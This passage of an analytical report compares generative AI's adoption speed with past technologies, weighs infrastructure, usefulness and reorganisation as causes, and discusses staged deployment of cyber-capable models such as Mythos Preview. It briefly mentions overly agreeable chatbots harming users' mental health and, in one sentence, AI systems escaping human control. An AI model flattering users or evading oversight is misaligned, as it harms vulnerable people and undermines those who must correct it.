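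| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI | 45% in spring 2026 | 7 | 3.5 |

The shares are from Esposito and Zhang, who date the internet only from its commercial opening in 1995. Measured from ChatGPT's release, generative AI spread at work about 3.4 times as fast as the PC and 1.7 times as fast as the internet. Measured from GPT-2's release, it spread 2.3 times as fast as the PC and slightly slower than the internet.

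GPT-2 is a strange choice for a first usable product, because OpenAI published it as a research model and few people outside the field ever used it. OpenAI began selling access to its successor, GPT-3, in 2020. Counting from then would cut the time to the mass standard from 3.7 years to about two and a half. The finding that this stage has stayed near four years is based on only two technologies, so changing one date is enough to overturn it.

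But an early start date suits the question of warning time better than ChatGPT's launch does, because by 2020 a careful observer could already have seen that language models were improving quickly. If Esposito and Zhang are even roughly right about the years between product and mass standard, existing infrastructure did little to shorten them. The wait from 2019 was about as long as the wait from 1977, even though very few homes had a computer in 1977, while by 2019 most Americans had a smartphone and cloud companies were renting out computing power by the hour. The wait ended only with better models and an easier way of using them, which an app store can't supply.

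Among firms, AI's lead in adoption speed disappears when adoption is timed from GPT-2's release. In October 2026, more than seven years after that release, 24% of US employers used AI. That is close to the 25% of workers who used a computer in 1984, seven years after the first home computers, though the comparison is rough because it sets employers against workers. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened.

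### What existing infrastructure can explain

The contrast between devices and apps is the best simple evidence that infrastructure matters. Telephones and washing machines took decades to spread through one rich country. TikTok, Instagram and ChatGPT each reached a billion people worldwide in under eight years, and all three ran on devices their users already had. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981. ChatGPT would surely have spread more slowly if people had needed to buy a special machine for it.

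Assistants built into existing apps are a more specific test of whether infrastructure speeds adoption, because they have an extra channel to users that ChatGPT lacked. Meta put Meta AI into WhatsApp and Instagram and counted a billion monthly users after 20 months, less than half the time ChatGPT took. Google's Gemini, which comes with Android phones, took about 41 months. Meta AI's speed is hard to explain without the apps it was built into.

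These figures come from the companies, though, and a monthly user may be someone who tapped a button once. In May 2026 the research company Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google announced 900 million. Meta has given no total for Meta AI since May 2025. A ready-made audience also doesn't guarantee success. Grok, which is built into the social network X, had 117 million monthly users in March 2026, more than two years after its launch. The News in Data points out that the filing with this figure doesn't explain how it counts use inside X.

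Infrastructure explains the timing less well. In the European data, about 8% of firms used AI in both 2021 and 2023, but the share rose to 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Firms had broadband, cloud services and office software throughout, and many kinds of AI, such as speech recognition and text analysis, were already on sale in 2021. The big change was the arrival of ChatGPT and similar products in late 2022 and 2023. The survey also added AI-generated pictures and sound to its list in 2025, but that can't explain the rise in 2024.

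OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates chatbot use from visits to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. Across the countries in the Global Partnership on AI, the average share of people who visited at least one of these sites in a month rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. In Singapore it rose from 36% to 63%. New internet connections can't have caused Singapore's increase, because nearly everyone there was already online. Those existing connections made it possible for so many people to start using chatbots within a year.

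### Countries and income

Differences in Claude use between countries seem to support the infrastructure explanation. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Scores rise strongly with national income, and people in richer countries generally also have better internet access.

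But access alone can't produce gaps this large. If every working-age Singaporean were online and only a third of working-age Nigerians were, that would account for a threefold difference in use, but the actual difference is about 23-fold. Infrastructure in a broader sense could explain more of it, because many people who are online have a slow or expensive connection and no computer. Large gaps also remain between countries where almost everyone is online. For example, Israel's score was more than twice Canada's score of 2.9. Some of that gap may come from measuring use of Claude in particular, since people use Claude heavily for programming and Israel has many programmers.

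Income is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from infrastructure. In early 2025, more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI, but fewer than 10% did in Greece, Bulgaria, Poland and Romania. Richer countries tend to have faster connections, but also more office jobs, more graduates and more money for subscriptions. Earlier research that Bick and colleagues cite found that rich countries were also the first to adopt a wide range of past technologies. We would therefore expect income and AI use to be correlated even if digital infrastructure made no difference.

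Poorer countries may be catching up. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT use per head grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere in the second quarter of 2026. If poor infrastructure sets a hard limit on use, many of these countries don't seem to have reached it. But OpenAI's map shows changes in each country's rank, so we can't tell from it how much the gap with richer countries has narrowed.

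### People and firms that are already connected

AI use also differs widely among people who all have the necessary equipment. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses web browsing records from home computers in the US, so everyone in the data had a computer and a connection. ChatGPT use still varied substantially with household demographics. Liu and Wang (2026) found something similar in website traffic from many countries up to March 2024, according to *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026). College graduates made up a larger share of chatbot users than of Google users, although anyone who can open Google can generally open a chatbot.

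Employers make a large difference to whether workers use AI. Bick and colleagues surveyed the US and six European countries in early 2026 and found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, against 32% of Europeans. They estimated that about 55% of the gap would close if European workers had the same mix of ages, education, jobs, industries and firm sizes as American workers. When they also allowed for whether employers encouraged their staff to use AI, the gap almost disappeared.

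Encouragement may partly result from use, because managers whose staff already find AI helpful have more reason to recommend it. But another finding from the same surveys suggests that employers matter. Use for work was 18% to 68% higher in the United States than in the European countries, while use outside work was only 11% to 41% higher. Using AI at home takes little more than a phone, but using it at work may also require permission and perhaps an account that the firm pays for.

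For firms, the most relevant existing infrastructure is probably the cloud. A company that already keeps its records there should find it easier to connect an AI system to them. But even if cloud customers adopt AI sooner, that would be only weak evidence that the cloud helps. Bick and colleagues found more AI use in better-managed firms, and research they cite found that well-managed firms also invested more in earlier information technology. Such firms could therefore lead in both cloud and AI use even if the cloud did nothing to help them adopt AI.

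A better test would compare similar firms that got cloud access at different times for reasons outside their control, such as a regulator lifting a ban on storing certain records in the cloud. Esposito and Zhang's economic model also can't show whether infrastructure is why AI is spreading faster, because it assumes that established businesses already have the infrastructure they need.

### Free, easy, useful and famous

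OpenAI had sold access to similar language models through its API since 2020, mainly to programmers, and the public took little notice. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The internet was the same in October 2022, before the launch, as it was in December. But ChatGPT was free from the start and let people type ordinary sentences into a simple chat page, which helps to explain its speed. It was also better at conversation than the earlier models. Because these changes arrived together, we can't tell how much each one mattered.

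The effects of price and infrastructure are also hard to separate. ChatGPT cost its users nothing only because they had already paid for a phone or a laptop. If they had needed to buy a $1,500 machine to use it, it would not have been free in practice. Attempts to attribute, say, 40% of how fast ChatGPT spread to infrastructure and 20% to price are unlikely to work, because each made the other more effective.

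There is clearer evidence that AI is spreading quickly because it is useful. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 9.4% of students at one US liberal arts college had used generative AI for their studies before spring 2023, and 82.7% had by autumn 2024. About 45% of American adults used it for any purpose in the second half of 2024. Most other adults have good internet access too, but chatbots are very good at the reading and writing that colleges assign to students. Usefulness may not be the whole explanation, since students are also young and hear quickly what their friends are using. The study also relied on students' memories of when they had started.

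Medical secretaries are the opposite case. They work at computers all day, and a common measure of which jobs AI can help with predicts that 61% of them would use it, but only 16.8% do. The St. Louis Fed article suggests that privacy rules and the cost of mistakes hold back use in work with sensitive records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers may have fewer computers at work, but they don't face the same privacy rules, and 49% of them use AI in their jobs, about twice as many as predicted.

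Publicity probably matters too. Anthropic has offered Claude to consumers since July 2023, with a chat page much like ChatGPT's. The analytics company Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app had 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million a year later. Phones and app stores changed little in that year, so better models and more press coverage are likelier causes of the increase. The effect of publicity is difficult to measure separately because better models also attract more press.

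Of the explanations for AI's faster spread, experience with AI matters most for the next capability. The St. Louis Fed article reports that workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, while age, education and sex explain little of the difference between people doing similar work. Some of the link between experience and use must be selection, since people who find AI useful are more likely to keep using it. OpenAI says that trials in companies are shorter because so many employees already know ChatGPT, though it has an interest in telling customers this.

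If experience does speed up later use, existing users have become part of the infrastructure. People may then start using the next free capability in ChatGPT faster than they took up ChatGPT itself, which started with no users in 2022.

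## Does fast access mean fast impact?

Fast access leads to fast impact only when little else has to happen afterwards. A fraudster can try a new voice-cloning tool the day it appears. A hospital may get a new diagnostic model just as quickly, but it can't safely change how it treats patients that same day.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's main effects will arrive slowly. They accept that digital technology can reach billions of devices at once, but they expect the transformative economic effects to take decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal," so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

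### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that are often all called "AI progress". Methods are the techniques behind AI, such as large language models, and they can improve suddenly. Applications are the products companies build with those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. A major technology may also require changes in how firms work, social customs and the law, and these usually take longest.

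Applications are slow to build where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and similar games, became better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But that took over two decades, because companies couldn't put unreliable cars on public roads just to learn faster.

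Existing software can deliver an AI tool quickly, but somebody still has to find the tool's faults. Epic, whose record-keeping software many hospitals already used, offered them a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already begun to treat.

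In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object that "deployment is not diffusion". They think instant deployment has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, and they admit that it has also taken away a chance to learn gradually. People who got dial-up internet in the 1990s had often waited years for computers to become cheaper, and had practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. Today's users get a new AI ability all at once and have to decide whether to trust it without that practice.

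Few ChatGPT users chose reasoning models before GPT-5, which is good evidence that people don't necessarily use the AI capabilities they have access to. But use of these models rose sharply within days once OpenAI changed the default. Some barriers to diffusion are therefore much weaker than they look, although a developer can't remove others, such as a hospital's procedures, by changing a default.

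### Electric motors in old factories

Factory electrification is the best-known evidence that a technology can be available for decades before it raises productivity. The economic historian Paul David studied it in 1990 to explain why computers seemed to have done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years afterwards electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", as Narayanan and Kapoor summarise David's work.

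In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts. When electricity came, many owners only replaced the engine with a big electric motor. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, point out that this saved some energy. But the building and the order of the work stayed the same, so the gains were small.

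The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, an arrangement called the unit drive. They could then take out the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and line up the machines in the order of the work, as Antoine Buteau's *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* explains. Workers got more autonomy, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* dates the resulting acceleration in US manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

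Firms that give staff a chatbot and change nothing else look a lot like the factories that kept their shafts. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Baily and colleagues cite, more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on overall earnings.

However, the 40 years include both the wait for electric power and the time factories took to reorganise around it. In 1900, 18 years after Edison's station opened, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to David's figures in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Firms adopting AI can mostly skip the first delay because the infrastructure already exists. The remaining period of roughly 20 years is a fairer guide to how long reorganisation takes.

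Even 20 years may be too long for an office, which can change its procedures without a new building, but it may be too short for some institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

### The drop-in worker

The factory comparison assumes that people have to do the work of fitting the technology in. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected AI to take over much of that work. He predicted that within a few years AI would develop from a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could bring in much as it brings in a new employee. The agent would join the company's chat, use the same programs as everyone else and spend weeks completing a project on its own. The company wouldn't have to redesign much, because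 its systems already suit people who work through a computer.

Aschenbrenner also thought the economic effects could come in a jump. Connecting a weak model to a firm's systems is tedious, so many firms might not do so before a much better model arrived that needed less help. Slow adoption up to now would then be a poor guide to the next few years. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that impacts may be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show AI will continue to behave like past technologies.

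Existing infrastructure matters more to this argument than to any other. If an agent can use email, shared documents and a staff login, decades of investment in office software have already prepared the workplace for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI won't remove barriers outside the AI. For example, much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing its records. They also find that AI often speeds up a part of the job that wasn't a bottleneck, because earlier software had already made that part efficient.

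Programming is the best place to test the two views, since agents there can already do long tasks. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked at GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, and found that coding agents were spreading quickly and broadly, including in important organisations. The median AI-assisted change contained three times as many lines as the median human one, and very large changes were about twice as common among AI-assisted changes. The study probably counted many AI-assisted changes as human, so the real difference may be bigger. However, more lines don't necessarily mean more useful software.

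By October 2026, agents were opening more than a third of all pull requests on GitHub, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A pull request is a proposal to change a shared program. The number that agents opened had grown sixfold in six months. Agents had joined a process that programmers built for each other, which is close to what Aschenbrenner described.

But programming suits agents unusually well because the work is all text, automatic tests can catch many mistakes in minutes, and a team can undo a bad change. Microsoft's figure also counts proposals, which a person may still have to read before accepting. GitHub wasn't fully ready for its new users either, and Microsoft said it was adding capacity and rebuilding the site's core architecture to cope with them.

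Elsewhere, AI companies still send people to help customers put their systems to use. OpenAI has "forward deployed engineers" who work at customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and even directly with farmers. Microsoft said in October 2026 that it had similar teams helping customers with its Discovery software for scientists. Customers would have little use for these engineers if an agent could start work immediately without help.

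The unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise may prove a weaker barrier than they expect. A new employee picks it up by asking colleagues and reading old messages, and an agent can do some of that too. Microsoft now lets agents draw on a customer's emails, meetings and chats, and nearly 60,000 customers were using this or related services in October, 25% more than three months earlier. The need for permission seems a stronger barrier. An agent might prepare an application to a medical regulator in an afternoon, but the regulator will still want evidence from patients, and faster paperwork doesn't shorten the time they take to recover.

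The drop-in argument is convincing for work that people do entirely on computers and can check quickly. For most other work, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has been more convincing so far. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

### Fast and slow tasks in the same hospital

Differences between industries fit this division fairly well. Programmers took up coding assistants within a few years, while medical systems that match human experts still face years of approval and training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts expect the use of self-driving vehicles to still be limited in 2030 because of public resistance, missing infrastructure and opposition from regulators. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the technical staff and money to connect AI to their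 existing systems.

An industry's average can hide large differences between tasks. Microsoft says its software, which helps with administrative work such as writing up visits, handled 30 million patient encounters in the third quarter of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. A mistake in the notes can matter, but the doctor who was in the room can correct it.

Doctors' use of AI for diagnosis has grown more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors said they used AI, but only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Doctors who let software write their notes may still not let it choose a treatment, so a single forecast for "AI in healthcare" would be wrong about either paperwork or medical decisions.

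Expert opinion isn't a reliable guide to how long the slow tasks will take. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the predicted gap between machines outperforming humans at every task and the full automation of labour fell from 104 years to 69 in one year. Deployment can't have sped up that much in that time, so the answers mostly reflect how difficult the question is.

### Hours of use and paid seats

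Narayanan and Kapoor want to measure AI use in hours, because counting users treats someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as someone who works with an agent all day. Researchers found that generative AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in the United States in August 2024, and thought this might raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or a quarter of a point for each 1% of hours.

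By August 2026, workers were using generative AI for 5.3% of their working hours, according to the Harvard tracker's estimate. That is at least 50% more than in 2024, while the share of workers using AI for their jobs had grown by only about 20%. If the 2024 and 2026 estimates are comparable, much of the growth came from people using AI for longer. The average user at work now spends about 13% of their working hours with it, or around five hours in a 40-hour week. The 2024 conversion from hours of use to productivity would put the gain at about 1.3 percentage points. That is substantial for a whole economy, but it took nearly four years to build up.

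Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, is a cleaner test of what an existing channel can achieve. When Microsoft began selling it to large companies in November 2023, the customers already had the programs, the logins and a contract with Microsoft.

| | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million business subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
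| July 2026 | More than 30 million | About 7% |

The January figures come from Foley's *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (2026), and the July seat count comes from UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*. The subscriber base has grown a little since January, so the July share is probably slightly lower than the table shows.

More than two and a half years after the launch, roughly 14 out of 15 people in the installed base didn't have a paid seat. Price explains some of this. The figures also leave out subscribers who use the more basic Copilot Chat without a paid seat, though they may include paid seats that nobody uses. Still, few products have a better channel to office workers, and that channel alone wasn't enough to bring about widespread paid adoption.

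But the number of seats doubled in six months. Microsoft reported in October that daily Copilot users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Volkswagen had just announced plans to give Copilot to over 330,000 employees. If seats kept doubling every six months, half of the subscribers would have one by early 2028. Two figures are a poor basis for a forecast, and the keenest customers probably bought first, so growth may slow. Even so, a regulator who concluded from January's 3% that there was plenty of time could soon be wrong.

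### A test with payroll data

If AI had already changed work greatly and suddenly, employment figures should show it. Esposito and Zhang built an economic model to see what different speeds of change would look like. In the model, AI's computing becomes 50% more efficient, and starting a new product takes a quarter less effort. Firms give a task to AI when doing so costs less than a worker, even after counting the time people spend checking and correcting the AI's work.

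Each product then needs fewer hours of paid work. Whether total hours fall depends on how quickly firms can expand. A firm that can find new customers at once will need almost as many hours as before, because it will produce more. If finding them takes years, hours drop first and recover later. In the model's main version with slow expansion, firms would take about three and a half years to get halfway to a new level of output, if that level stayed fixed.

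| How the gain arrives | How firms expand | Largest fall in paid hours | Hours recover after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Immediately | 0.07% | 4.1 years |
| All at once | Gradually | 4.6% | 3 years |
| Over seven years | Gradually | 0.23% | 6.8 years |

A 4.6% fall in hours within a year would be hard to miss, and US figures up to the first quarter of 2026 show no fall close to that size. Esposito and Zhang also compared 72 industries and found that established workplaces lost slightly more jobs in industries where language models can do more of the work. The difference was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be chance. They conclude that the data rule out a sudden gain of this size. Even a gain spread over two years could have cut hours by 1.1% to 1.9%, which they think would have shown up as a stall in employment.

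A gain spread over seven years, roughly the observed pace of adoption, would not show up in payroll figures, which can't distinguish a 0.23% dip from no effect. The test is therefore good evidence against a shock that has already happened, but it can't show whether a slow change is under way.

The conclusion also depends on firms expanding gradually. As the first row shows, even a sudden gain would barely reduce hours if firms could expand at once. Employment was recovering from the pandemic for part of the period, which makes it harder to say what would have happened without AI. The data end in March 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and later models.

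Young workers may be feeling an effect that doesn't show up in the totals. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. A tracker by the company Revelio Labs showed a 20% gap in August 2026. Danish records, by contrast, rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption. If AI substantially reduces employment, early signs are more likely to appear in hiring for junior jobs than in total payroll.

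### When the data centres are full

Infrastructure can also slow AI down when data centres run short of chips. Before AI, a software company could usually serve one more customer at almost no cost, but an AI agent that works all day uses expensive computing the whole time.

Cloud companies have been short of that computing for a while. In October 2025, Microsoft expected its shortage to last until at least June 2026 (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). It still had problems a year later, when some computing capacity it had ordered from outside suppliers for the third quarter of 2026 arrived late. Anthropic set its two-week limit on Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions because of a similar worry about capacity.

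A new chip factory usually takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so even if demand rises suddenly, chip production can't quickly grow beyond what existing factories can make. If a new capability made every office worker want an agent at once, many would have to wait or pay more.

The shortage hasn't stopped growth, however. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft also increased the amount of Copilot work its systems could process by more than 50% in one quarter, partly through better software. A forecaster who assumes a fixed number of users per chip will soon underestimate how many people the available chips can serve.

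A shortage of computing power mainly delays the effects that need a lot of it. Running agents across a large company takes far more computing power than writing a few hundred fraudulent emails or cloning one voice. Smaller models can also run without a data centre. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that new computers make it possible to run "last year's frontier models on your laptop". A shortage may therefore delay large, legitimate projects without delaying small criminal ones.

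### What each effect still needs after access

The fastest effects, including fraud, fake sexual images and some cyberattacks, require only a willing user. Many tools for making fake content are free or cheap, require no technical skill and let the user remain anonymous, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In one study it cites, listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time. Criminals have already used cloned voices and faked video to get executives to transfer millions. In a survey in ten countries, 2.2% of respondents said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Nobody has good figures for how common AI-enabled crime is overall, partly because victims are often too embarrassed to report it.

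In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that their argument about slow diffusion doesn't cover these cases, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They expect society to cope by strengthening its defences. But an attacker can use a new capability within a week, while a school, a hospital or a power company has to find money and staff for this work and test each repair before installing it.

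Programs that automatically search software for flaws have been freely available for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that they have helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall a period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. So even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers can do a lot of damage first.

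Other effects depend on people changing their habits. Someone has to start asking a chatbot for medical advice, or talking to an AI companion every evening, before either can affect their life much. The habit may take months to form, but nobody else has to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by the harm that overly agreeable chatbots have done to some users' mental health.

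Like the factories, organisations generally have to be redesigned before AI can bring large productivity gains or large job losses. Programming teams have gone furthest in this redesign, while most office workers who use Microsoft's software don't even have a paid Copilot licence.

Self-driving cars and medical diagnosis need permission or physical equipment, and often both. Some malicious uses face similar limits. A person who wants to make a biological weapon won't ask for permission, but would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

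Ready-made channels shorten the warning time for all of these effects, but by very different proportions. The next table uses the same made-up lags as the first hypothetical example. Release comes six months after demonstration, and access follows half a month after release with the channels or 24 months after release without them. The time from access to each effect is also made up, and is the same in both cases.

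| Still needed after access | Months from access to effect | Warning time without channels | Warning time with channels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A willing user | 1 | 31 | 7.5 | 76% |
| A new personal habit | 12 | 42 | 18.5 | 56% |
| A redesigned organisation | 60 | 90 | 66.5 | 26% |
| Permission and physical equipment | 120 | 150 | 126.5 | 16% |

Warning time falls by 23.5 months in every row. For an effect that needs only a willing user, this is most of the original warning. An institution that takes 30 months to respond would once have been ready a month before such an effect, and would now be 22.5 months late. The same institution would still be ready three years before an effect that needs redesigned organisations.

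The real difference between the rows could be smaller if better AI speeds up reorganisation, as Aschenbrenner expects. A new default could also shorten the time in the second row, as it did for reasoning models.

An effect can also move from one row to another. Someone who can order dangerous genetic material from a company that doesn't check its customers needs less equipment and skill of their own. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend better screening of such orders, which would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

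## How much time can staged deployment buy?

Staged deployment means releasing a system to growing groups of users, or with growing permissions, instead of to everyone at once. Developers can use it to restore some of the delay that existing digital channels have removed. The best test so far came in 2026, when AI models became much better at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic held back its strongest model, which gave defenders roughly five to seven months before anyone could download a similar one. By the end of that period, most of the flaws on the main public list still had no recorded fix.

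### Forms of staged deployment

OpenAI made staged deployment well known in 2019 with its GPT-2 language model. The company worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading text, so it published the smallest of four versions in February and the larger ones in May, August and November. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so OpenAI's last ten weeks or so of waiting achieved very little.

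In the strictest form of staged deployment, the developer first gives access only to a small trusted group, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, while everyone else waits. The developer can pick organisations whose software millions of others depend on, so that one repair protects many people.

A developer can also sort users by verified identity. Anyone can use the ordinary version, and people who prove that they do legitimate security work get more access. OpenAI's trusted access programme gives qualifying defenders a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026, *Beyond Glasswing*). Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2026, when it merged its small-group programme with another and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

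Companies with large consumer services often release a change to a small percentage of users first and raise the percentage if nothing goes wrong. This can catch accidents, although a rare fault may not show up in a small group. It does little against deliberate misuse, because a random sample of users can include attackers and a consumer rollout can finish quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout took little more than a day for most people.

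Developers of open-weight models can withhold the weights while they sell access through an app and an API. Customers can use the model immediately, and the developer gets a trial period in which it can still block requests, ban users or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are out. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so its trial period lasted less than two weeks.

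A delay helps outsiders prepare only if they know what is coming, so Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April mattered as much as its decision to limit access. If Anthropic had kept the model secret for six months and then released it to everyone, the company would have had six more months to test it, but banks and hospitals would have had no warning.

### Why a head start runs out

The adaptation buffer ends when a capability becomes widely available, and falling costs make that hard to prevent. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner notes that training the best model costs more every year, while matching a level of capability that somebody has already reached gets cheaper. A government can therefore watch the leading developers by tracking a few huge computing clusters, but a rule meant to keep a certain hacking ability away from criminals would have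 to cover more people and machines every year.

Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

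Training costs fall because chips improve, researchers find training methods that need less computing, and developers can train a new model partly on the answers of an existing one, which is called distillation. If training costs C dollars today and the cost falls by a factor of k every year, a group with a budget of B dollars can afford it after log(C/B)/log(k) years. In a made-up example where training costs $100 million today and the cost falls threefold each year, a group with $10 million would wait 2.1 years and a group with $1 million would wait 4.2. Under these assumptions, even a measure that made training ten times as expensive would add only 2.1 years to the wait.

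Most groups won't have to wait that long, because one well-funded developer can pay for the training and publish the weights. Everyone else then pays only to run the model, which can be cheap. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro performed about as well on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

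Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay its end by keeping the strongest models private and publishing open equivalents months or years later. Researchers can start it earlier by spotting dangerous capabilities sooner. For example, AI companies test how much their models would help someone make a biological weapon. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. She thought the buffer for that capability had already begun and that work on defences should start.

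Earlier forecasts have an advantage over delays because a competitor can end a delay by releasing its own model, but it can't undo preparations people have already made.

Toner acknowledges that buffers may be too short. Somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to prepare. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

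### Mythos Preview and its first rival

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic took this approach because it expected many other models to gain the same abilities and wanted to give trusted defenders a head start on attackers.

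The head start looked very short at first. AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

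OpenAI released GPT-5.5 beyond a small circle of partners, an approach Ee and Kraprayoon describe as broader distribution with safeguards that vary between groups of users. But OpenAI kept the weights closed, so it could still monitor use and ban accounts. Attackers could try to use a model with some of the same abilities, but they had to do it on OpenAI's computers and get past its safeguards.

Comparing three runs with two also makes the models look closer than they were. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, while Glasswing partners had a much stronger one. A newer version that AISI tested in May completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also completed a second exercise, which no earlier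 model had completed, in 3 of 10.

Ten runs are too few to measure the gap well. If two models were equally good, a difference as large as 2 against 6 would still occur by chance about one time in six. Epoch AI's combined index of about 15 cybersecurity tests is better evidence. It puts the partners' version of Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend (with a wide uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Still, Glasswing partners probably had a noticeably better model than the public did for at least a few months.

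### When could anyone download it?

A head start ends more completely when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model than when a rival releases a closed one, because nobody can monitor every copy of the published weights. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

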